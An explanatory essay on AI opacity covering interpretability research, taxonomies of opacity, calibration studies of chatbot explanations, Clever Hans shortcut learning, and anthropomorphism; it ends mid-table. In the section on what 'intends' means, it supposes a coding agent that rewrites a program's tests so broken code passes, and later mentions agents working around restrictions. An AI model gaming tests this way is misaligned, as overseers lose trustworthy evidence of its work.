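# How AI opacity misleads people about what systems know and intend, and complicates responsibility for what they do

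## What is hidden in a learned system, and from whom

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant workings. Opacity is typical of systems built by machine learning, from the models banks use to score loan applicants to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers do not write the rules these systems use to turn a question into an answer, and often they cannot say afterwards what the rules are. People who cannot see how a system works still form beliefs about what it knows and wants, and those beliefs can be wrong. Opacity also complicates responsibility when a system does harm, because blame and legal liability usually depend on what somebody knew, controlled or could have foreseen, which is hard to establish when nobody can follow the process.

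### How training sets the weights

In a conventional program, a person writes the rules and the computer applies them to data. Walmsley (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that in machine learning, people supply the data and the computer comes up with the rules. A bank customer may understand a conventional program no better than a learned one. But because somebody wrote each line of the conventional program, another person could in principle read the code and work out what it will do.

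Learned systems today are usually neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions made of simple units ("neurons") arranged in layers. A network's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out more or less random, so the outputs are useless at first. In each round of training, the network receives an example and produces an output, a formula measures how far that output is from the desired one, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the fragment that comes next. For a loan model, the example is a past customer's file and the desired output is whether that customer repaid. After enough rounds the errors are small, but nobody has chosen the value of any particular weight.

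As Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the kind of network, the learning procedure and the data, but not the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. Zednik also counts this as a strength, because learning can find subtle solutions that people would be unlikely to find. It also makes networks opaque, because people don't have a description ready for a rule they would not have thought of. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares networks to plants, which people grow, rather than bridges, which people construct, and notes that steam engines worked for a long time before anyone understood the physics.

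### What people can inspect

A user sees a model's outputs. Many current language models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before or between their answers and actions, and users may see some of it. Whoever holds the model's files can read the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns input into output, which differ every time. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes the path from input to output: software cuts the words into chunks called tokens and converts them to numbers, the numbers pass through the layers, and the last layer yields one new token. This repeats until there is a sentence.

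The chain of thought is an output, so whether it accurately describes the process behind the answer needs separate checking, even though its plain language makes it look like the most useful item here.

A developer can look at every number in a network and still be far from understanding it. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making this point about a glass of water. Even if a computer could track every molecule in the glass, someone would still have to find the turbulence or the temperature in the data. A network presents the same difficulty on a large scale, because the biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026).

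A learned system is hard to understand partly because of its size, but also because its individual weights don't refer to anything in particular, unlike the word "income" in a hand-written rule such as "refuse if income is below 20,000". Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, say that a weight's value has only an instrumental meaning, as the value that kept the prediction error low. Zednik adds that weights interact in ways that make their joint effect almost impossible to predict, and that the abstract properties a network picks up often don't correspond to individual weights. A person could therefore know every weight and still lack the facts that would explain an answer.

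Researchers have tried to find those facts in the activations, with mixed success. They first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of publications by the AI company Anthropic. In 2023 researchers turned to combinations of neurons and had some success with a tiny 512-neuron model, in which one combination appeared to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that on closer inspection such a combination might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God, and that different teams that mapped the same model got different maps.

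In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued that much of the apparent mess in neural networks came from bad tools and a failure of imagination. A standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more modern model, the preliminary estimate is roughly 90% of the units that Cammarata counted. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns that the old and new percentages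 are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises the more basic objection that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another neuron, so labelling the parts does not guarantee a complete picture.

That objection seems right, and describing individual neurons falls short of explaining why a model gave a certain answer. Still, the result counts against the stronger claim in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that opacity is an enduring property of such systems, built into their mathematics. Some of the networks' apparent opacity reflected the researchers studying them and the tools they had in 2023.

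### Opaque to someone, at some time

In work on computer simulations in science, Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at that time. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Humphreys leaves open what counts as relevant, since that depends on the process. Zednik counts an element as relevant if the person could cite it to explain the output or another step on the way to it.

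On this definition, calling a system a "black box" is incomplete without saying to whom it is opaque, and when. An engineer and a regulator can look at the same network and lack different information, because they have different questions.

Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, who could never check every step of such fast and complex computations. Zednik treats this impossibility as a practical limit of time, money and computing power, which better techniques can reduce. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two cases. A system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice, for instance because its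 makers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. Other systems may be opaque in principle. Wood and Rebera consider nearly all models trained on large datasets opaque both in practice and in principle.

### Three ways of sorting opacity

The best-known classification of opacity, from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article "How the machine 'thinks'", sorts it by cause: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the way learned algorithms operate when used at scale. Digressions Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and that opacity from scale is a variant of Humphreys's notion. The list is still useful because each cause has its own remedy. Secrecy calls for disclosure, lack of skill for teaching or an expert's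 help, and scale for research, which may not succeed.

Facchini and Termine sort opacity by what the person is missing. With *access opacity*, people cannot locate or follow the parts of the system, including its training data, training procedure and finished model. The causes they list for it are close to Burrell's three. With *semantic opacity*, people cannot attach a meaning to what the model has stored or to the steps it goes through. With *link opacity*, people cannot learn from the model why the thing it predicts happens, even if it predicts it very well. Their example is a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. Computer scientists regard a decision tree, which is a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, as a clear example of a transparent model. To this biologist, it is as opaque as a deep neural network because neither describes the mechanism.

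Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge. Opacity is *shallow* when the person affected does not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. It is *standard* when the experts do not know either, and *deep* when no expert could know, whatever the effort. Müller's cases of deep opacity concern data rather than the system's inner workings. Nobody can say today what people might learn from a set of records by using future methods or combining it with other records, and people have repeatedly identified individuals in datasets thought to be anonymous.

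The schemes only partly overlap. Burrell's secrecy is roughly Müller's shallow opacity, and Burrell's opacity from scale is roughly Müller's standard kind. Facchini and Termine would split that kind into problems of access and problems of meaning. Müller has no separate category for cases where someone receives the complete model but cannot read it. Only Facchini and Termine include link opacity, which would remain even if everybody understood the model perfectly.

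### A refused loan

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application to show how people in different roles need different things from the same system, and Zednik takes up the example. Suppose a bank trains a deep network on past customers' incomes, ages, home addresses and repayment records. The network gives each new applicant a risk score, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above a threshold set by senior staff. If the model were a short weighted sum, publishing the weights would explain most of it, but a deep network is harder to explain. Now suppose the bank turns an applicant down.

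The applicant may not know that a model was involved, let alone what data it used or what the score and cut-off were. The bank could readily supply all of this, and could correct a wrong address in the file if the applicant had the chance to spot it. Müller notes that an applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification, meaning reasons that would make the refusal fair, and a list of causes may not contain any. Tomsett and colleagues add that the applicant also wants to know what to change to get a better score next time.

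The clerk types in the income, date of birth and address, and reads off the score. Knowing how to do this isn't enough to explain the system. A clerk who says "the computer refused you" is sincere but explains almost nothing. If head office sent a memo, the clerk would learn about the cut-off and the reasons for it, but not how the network got from the address to the score.

An auditor checking the bank for discrimination has no access at first to its records or model, and disclosure removes that obstacle completely. With several thousand decisions, the auditor can compare refusal rates between groups without examining the network's internals. Discrimination is harder to show in a single case, because, as Walmsley observes, bias across a whole category of people shows up in statistics, whereas someone can usually defend one unfair decision with a plausible story. The auditor may establish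 that the model treats a neighbourhood badly and still be unable to show that a particular applicant was refused a loan for that reason.

The developer already has the weights, the training data and the activations, so there is nothing left to disclose. The developer can change the address in the file, run the model again and see the score drop. This shows that the address mattered for this applicant, but not what the network has learned about addresses or whether the same change would matter for the next person, whose other details differ. No one at the bank knows why people in that district repaid less often (link opacity), or what else the applicant's file might reveal if somebody combined it with other data (Müller's deep opacity).

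Disclosure would therefore give applicants most of the information they lack, but it would teach developers almost nothing. Banks have one respectable reason to withhold details, which is that applicants who know exactly how a score works can game it. But the system's complexity is a poor excuse for withholding a cut-off that a manager chose. What the law requires banks to tell applicants is a separate question.

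### What "knows" and "intends" can mean

People describe these systems with words made for people, such as "know" and "intend", which need plain definitions. In functional terms, a system knows something if it carries information that guides its behaviour. The loan network knows, in this sense, that customers from certain addresses defaulted more often, though it need not understand what a debt is.

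An Anthropic experiment on its model Claude shows how researchers can test for such knowledge. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it", and activity for the word "rabbit" appeared inside the network before the line began. The researchers then removed that concept or inserted another, such as "green", which changed the line Claude wrote. This intervention matters because observing the early activity alone would not have shown that it affected the line.

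A system intends an outcome, in the corresponding sense, if aiming at that outcome explains what it does across changed circumstances. The loan network intends nothing, because it produces a number and takes no steps to bring about a refusal. By contrast, a software agent whose task is to make a program pass its tests tries another repair if one fails, and that persistence is evidence of an aim. If it then rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, that is evidence that it was aiming to get the tests to pass, not to fix the program.

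Neither functional sense settles whether machines have minds. Wood and Rebera hold that machines only execute processes and cannot properly be said to decide or choose. Zednik is content to explain a computer's behaviour by its goals in some contexts and by its hardware in others. All three authors could accept the functional senses, because these senses involve no claim about experience or moral standing.

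Most people who deal with a learned system are in the same position as the applicant or the clerk. They see its outputs and judge from them what it knows and intends. What do they get wrong, and who should be held responsible when the system does harm that even its developer cannot explain?

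## How people misjudge what a system knows

Users judge what a chatbot knows mostly by reading its answers, so they may mistake a confident tone for knowledge. Developers also rely heavily on test scores, often over thousands of questions, and may wrongly assume that a system with a high score has learned what the test was supposed to measure.

### What readers take from an explanation

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. When it answers a multiple-choice question, anyone with access to those probabilities can see whether it put 95% on option C or only 40%. Users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from the words alone whether an answer is right.

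The researchers chose 350 multiple-choice questions for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for a third, GPT-4o mini. For multiple choice, they defined the model's confidence as the probability of the letter it chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters added up to one. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Then they told the model what it had answered and asked it to explain why.

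The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's probabilities, and most had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely mostly on the text. Ordinary explanations went to 122 participants. The other 179 read explanations that the model had been told to write at different lengths and in more or less confident tones.

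Scoring such estimates takes some care. People are well calibrated if the answers they are 80% sure of turn out to be right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

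N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, confₘ is the average confidence in that bin, and accₘ is the share of its answers that were right. A score of zero is perfect.

Suppose a user estimates how likely each of 20 answers is to be right. The user is 90% sure of ten answers, and six are right, a gap of 0.30. Of five answers rated at 60%, three are right, so there is no gap. Of the five rated at 40%, three are right, a gap of 0.20 in the other direction. The expected calibration error (ECE) is (10/20 × 0.30) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.20) = 0.20. The user's average confidence was 70% and 60% of the answers were right, so comparing only the averages would give an error of 0.10, half the ECE.

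The ECE does not measure another problem with this user's ratings. Exactly 60% of the answers were right at every level of confidence, so the ratings are useless for picking out the wrong ones. A user who had said "60%" every time would have had a perfect ECE but been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

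| Model | Whose confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers', wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
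| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Part of that overestimate comes from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of model confidence, so they included far more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected the usual quality would have overrated these answers without being wrong about the model in general. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the low AUC, because the models' own probabilities separated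 right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the same questions.

With GPT-3.5, people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were no better calibrated than the others, and there was no good evidence that they were better at spotting errors. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

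### Length and tone

People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

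Tone also strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure", and highest with "sure". Readers understood the wording, but in ordinary explanations it was only weakly related to how likely the answer was to be right.

The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever text best supports that answer. The experiment probably encouraged this, since the prompt supplied the answer and asked for reasons, and reasons written that way need not describe how the model arrived at the answer. The model's explanations were no more informative when the researchers asked it to express doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, velocity,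 as what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a bad argument against A and concluded that the answer was D.

A natural remedy is to match the wording to the model's probabilities. The bottom row for each model in the table suggests that this works, but the researchers got those results by reanalysing the 179 participants' ratings, keeping only those where the tone happened to fit the model's confidence. They did not run a new experiment in which people saw matched explanations. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get good results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649. Both are still clearly better than the scores for ordinary explanations, so the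 effect is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

Even with matched wording, participants' own answers did not get more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. A warning might help more in everyday use, since a user can look things up or ask somebody, which the experiment did not allow.

### Whether the model's own confidence is a good guide

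The models in that experiment, including GPT-3.5 from 2022, are old. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the gap between what readers believe and what is true may be smaller now. The remedy also works only if the model's confidence is accurate enough to be worth passing on. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study, meaning that the analysis plan was set beforehand. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

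That nine-point gap depends heavily on which questions the researchers picked. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, they did very well and were, with one exception, underconfident. An easier mix of questions could have eliminated the average gap.

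To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers wrote a set of questions called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person is known to have reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the stated average was 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the true probability did.

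Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, and vanity isn't needed to explain it in either case. If confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, it will be too high where accuracy is very low and too low where accuracy is very high. This is still a problem for users, because confidence is most inflated on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Across LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8%, but its accuracy was 53.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 53.4%, and its accuracy was 53.8%. The five models marketed as reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. So a good model's stated confidence can be a fairly reliable guide to its accuracy, at least on this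 test. LifeEval's questions make their difficulty unusually easy to see, though, because a margin of one year is obviously harder to hit than a margin of twenty, whereas an obscure legal question may look just like an easy one.

Michael and colleagues also ran into a problem with the token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues had used. If a model's reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", C becomes a very likely next token, whether or not the reasoning was sound. For models that reason in text before answering, which now include many of the most capable, the probability of the final letter is therefore a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be right.

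### From one success to the next task

Users tend to try a system on a few tasks, form an impression of what it is good at, and rely on it for similar tasks, rather than rate each answer. Judging people this way is reasonable. Somebody who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, because people learn the easier subject first.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people carry this habit over to language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions produced no change, since few people think that knowing about a television sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic.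 When people did revise their estimates, they did so in consistent ways that a small language model could learn to predict. According to its predictions, people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

Sometimes the revisions were badly mistaken. In two cases, people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get a second one right, but it got the second one wrong. In the first case, it worked out which position a football player would end up in after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. In the other, it answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but could not pick out the clearly wrong act when one person had stabbed somebody and another had taken away a son's games.

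A more capable model can do worse in practice if people overestimate what it knows. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each kind. The user quickly finds out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so gives it only those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The second model looks good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all thirty and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. Whether that is a worse result depends on how much harm a mistake does. The ten wrong answers could outweigh the ten extra right ones for somebody calculating doses, but not for somebody brainstorming.

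Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. They compared eight models by how well their performance matched what people would expect. GPT-4 ranked first when the imagined user relied on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, but last when the user demanded 99% certainty. This ranking is less convincing than the individual failures, because the eight models nearly tied at 99%, scoring between 0.379 and 0.392, and the human expectations in the comparison came from the small predictive model rather than from people directly.

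These failures also come from models that are now several generations old. In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the latest models still fail on things that people find easy. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another, given in Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

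The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers then counted a group of question variants as solved only if the model consistently got all of them right across repeated tries. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and some smaller models dropped drastically. Across all 18 models, the share of groups solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

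A user who sees one of the best models succeed at a task and expects it to succeed at a near-identical one will usually be right, though about one in seven groups of such tasks would include at least one failure. The failure rate for everyday questions is probably lower, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Google reports significant progress on the test over the preceding six months.

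Models still struggle most with pictures, which account for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, includes a counting category in which no model scored above 27.5%. The questions were chosen because models find them hard, so this score does not estimate how well models count in general. But it does show that someone who has watched a model solve a difficult physics problem should not assume that it can count the objects in a photograph.

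### Right answers from the wrong cue

Developers can judge a system on more than one or two answers. They usually hold back part of their data during training, test the finished system on it, and report the share it gets right. A high score on examples the system has never seen rules out plain memorisation, but it may not show that the system learned the subject. The held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, so any accidental clue in one set is likely to be in the other too.

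The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to small, unintended movements by people who knew the answer.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older kind of system called a Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The network was better overall, but the two scored almost the same on horses, with 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the older system.

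The researchers then used a technique that traces a system's output back to the pixels of the image and produces a heatmap of the parts that contributed most. For the network, these were the horse and rider, but for the older classifier they were often in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags when putting the collection together. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted one onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse.

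In the functional sense, the classifier knew that this tag goes with the label "horse", which was true of every picture its developers were likely to try. They were wrong about what it knew, and had no reason to suspect so from the score. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water under them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

The wrong lesson was harder to recognise in the best-known medical case, a model of pneumonia risk, because it was true of the data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in a 2015 paper on intelligible models for healthcare. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, trained on the same records, produced rules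 that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records, though, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

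A copyright tag has nothing to do with horses, but asthma patients in these hospitals did die less often, so learning this pattern would raise a model's score. The prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care. It would have been dangerous if a hospital had used it to decide who got that care, because the model would have recommended sending asthma patients home.

### Newer systems with inherited flaws

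Those two cases involved models that learned from labelled examples of a single task. Developers now often start with someone else's large general-purpose model and add a small classifier for their own purpose. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the general-purpose model can already rely on the wrong cues, and that everything developers build on it can inherit this reliance.

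Researchers simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), taken between 1992 and 2015, with 535 more recent images from a public collection that included COVID-19 cases. A medical image model called PubMedCLIP converted each scan into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learned to detect the disease from those numbers. Its accuracy was 88.6%, counting both classes equally.

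The classifier got every NIH scan right, but all of those scans predate the disease, so it could do this by recognising which collection a scan came from. On the newer collection, it was 75.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 40% of patients without COVID-19. Heatmaps showed that PubMedCLIP was treating pairs of infected patients' scans as similar because both had writing on them. A hospital might have tried the system because of its overall score of 88.6%, but the false alarm rate of 40% would rule it out.

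The researchers found a similar weakness in CLIP, a general image model that learns by matching pictures to text. A classifier built on CLIP told kinds of truck apart with 85.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the same logo on every picture, so that the logo no longer helped distinguish the trucks. This modest drop suggests that CLIP relied mostly on the truck and partly on the writing.

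A manager could not have told from a factory inspection system's original score how fragile it was. The system compared photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones, and at first it missed 4% of the defective items. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, one that smooths out fine-grained noise, it missed 26%, because it had been relying partly on that noise.

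Scores can also mislead because the test itself contains mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard academic questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on those questions. To gain marks, it would have to make the same mistake as the question's author or have seen the answer before.

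### Finding the wrong cue from outside

People can expose most of these errors without looking inside the system. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who investigated whether the horse Clever Hans could do sums, did not need to know anything about its brain. When he had people who did not know the answers ask the questions, the horse could no longer answer correctly.

The closest equivalent for a machine is to change the suspected cue and leave everything else alone, as the developer in the loan example did with the applicant's address. Erasing the copyright tag and adding a logo to every truck were tests of this kind. One could test the pneumonia model the same way by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk goes down.

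Another approach is to remove the evidence the system is supposed to use. If a model can still answer a question about a picture without seeing it, the model is getting the answer from somewhere else. *HumanSightBench* excluded questions that models could answer from the text alone.

Splitting up the score takes even less effort, and it was enough to reveal the problem with the COVID-19 classifier. But it requires a record of where each example came from, which developers don't always keep. It would also have missed the problem in the pneumonia case completely, because the model's predictions about asthma patients were correct and a separate score for them would have looked fine.

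A serious limitation of all these tests is that somebody has to suspect the right thing first. The deep network that recognised horses properly was identifying aeroplanes by the strips of padding that the software adds to make an image square, which for aeroplanes were usually plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through the network's heatmaps by hand. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups, and then confirmed it from outside by changing the padding. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise point out that their heatmap method, unlike the split score, did not require knowing which hospital collection a scan belonged to. Looking inside the model is often the better way to come up with a suspicion, even if an outside test is enough to confirm it.

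A developer who changed the asthma entry in the pneumonia model and saw the predicted risk fall would have confirmed that the model used asthma, but not learned what was wrong. Checking the records would have shown that the model was right to use it. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma could see why following the model's advice could kill them.

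## How unpredictable behaviour leads people to see purposes

People also form beliefs about what a system is trying to do. A user whose chatbot ignores an instruction three times may conclude that it doesn't want to comply, and a researcher who finds a software agent working around a restriction may conclude that it is scheming. These beliefs affect whom people blame. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010) that seeing something as humanlike has implications for whether it is accountable for its actions.

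### Predicting a machine without understanding it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, as De Santis and Rizzi (2025) summarise it in *Noosemia*, they interpret its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. They then expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

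Someone playing against a chess program can't trace its calculations during a game, but can assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. If they leave their queen undefended, they can predict from this assumption that the program will take it. This approach, called the intentional stance, is most useful when the mechanism is too complicated to follow, so it is a natural choice for anyone dealing with an opaque system.

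Dennett justifies the intentional stance by how well it predicts behaviour. He thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way across many situations, a conclusion that many philosophers reject. The functional sense of "intends" uses Dennett's test without assuming his conclusion.

Observers can rarely tell from a single action which desire to attribute. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, imagine a robot that moves away when a person approaches. One observer may think it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. To decide between these explanations, observers need to see how the robot acts in other situations, such as when the person doesn't need the space.

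### The wish to predict and control

Anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike characteristics, intentions or emotions to things that aren't human. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo theorise that people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand, predict and control what they are dealing with (effectance motivation), and when they lack human company. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley gives the example of drivers, who make no inferences about a car that starts but give it a mind and get angry at it when it doesn't.

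Dennett justifies attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. That doesn't justify a driver attributing spite to a car with a flat battery, because it won't help anyone predict when the car will start. A mechanic would switch to the physical stance and predict the car's behaviour from its physical condition. People may attribute minds to things because they want a prediction, whether or not they get a good one.

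Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of this motive in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, beginning with two surveys of students. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or to behave as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63). But unreliable computers may also be older, or belong to people who know less about computers, so the researchers then ran experiments.

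In the first experiment, 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that resembles a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Participants then rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. They gave higher ratings to gadgets described as unpredictable, even though they found those gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so liking alone doesn't explain the effect.

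Another 23 people rated similar gadgets while in a brain scanner. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that people use when thinking about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not mean their ratings only figuratively. But the region also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so the scans are only suggestive.

In a third experiment, 55 museum visitors put ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers were random. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, and others got eight of one and two of the other. In a fourth, 63 people watched videos of a robot called R1 that stopped just before the end of an action. Some had to predict what came next and were paid a dollar for each correct answer. The robot's behaviour was identical for everyone, so the extra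 attributions these viewers made must have come from their task and payment.

| What people rated | Scale | Unpredictable, or paid to predict | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
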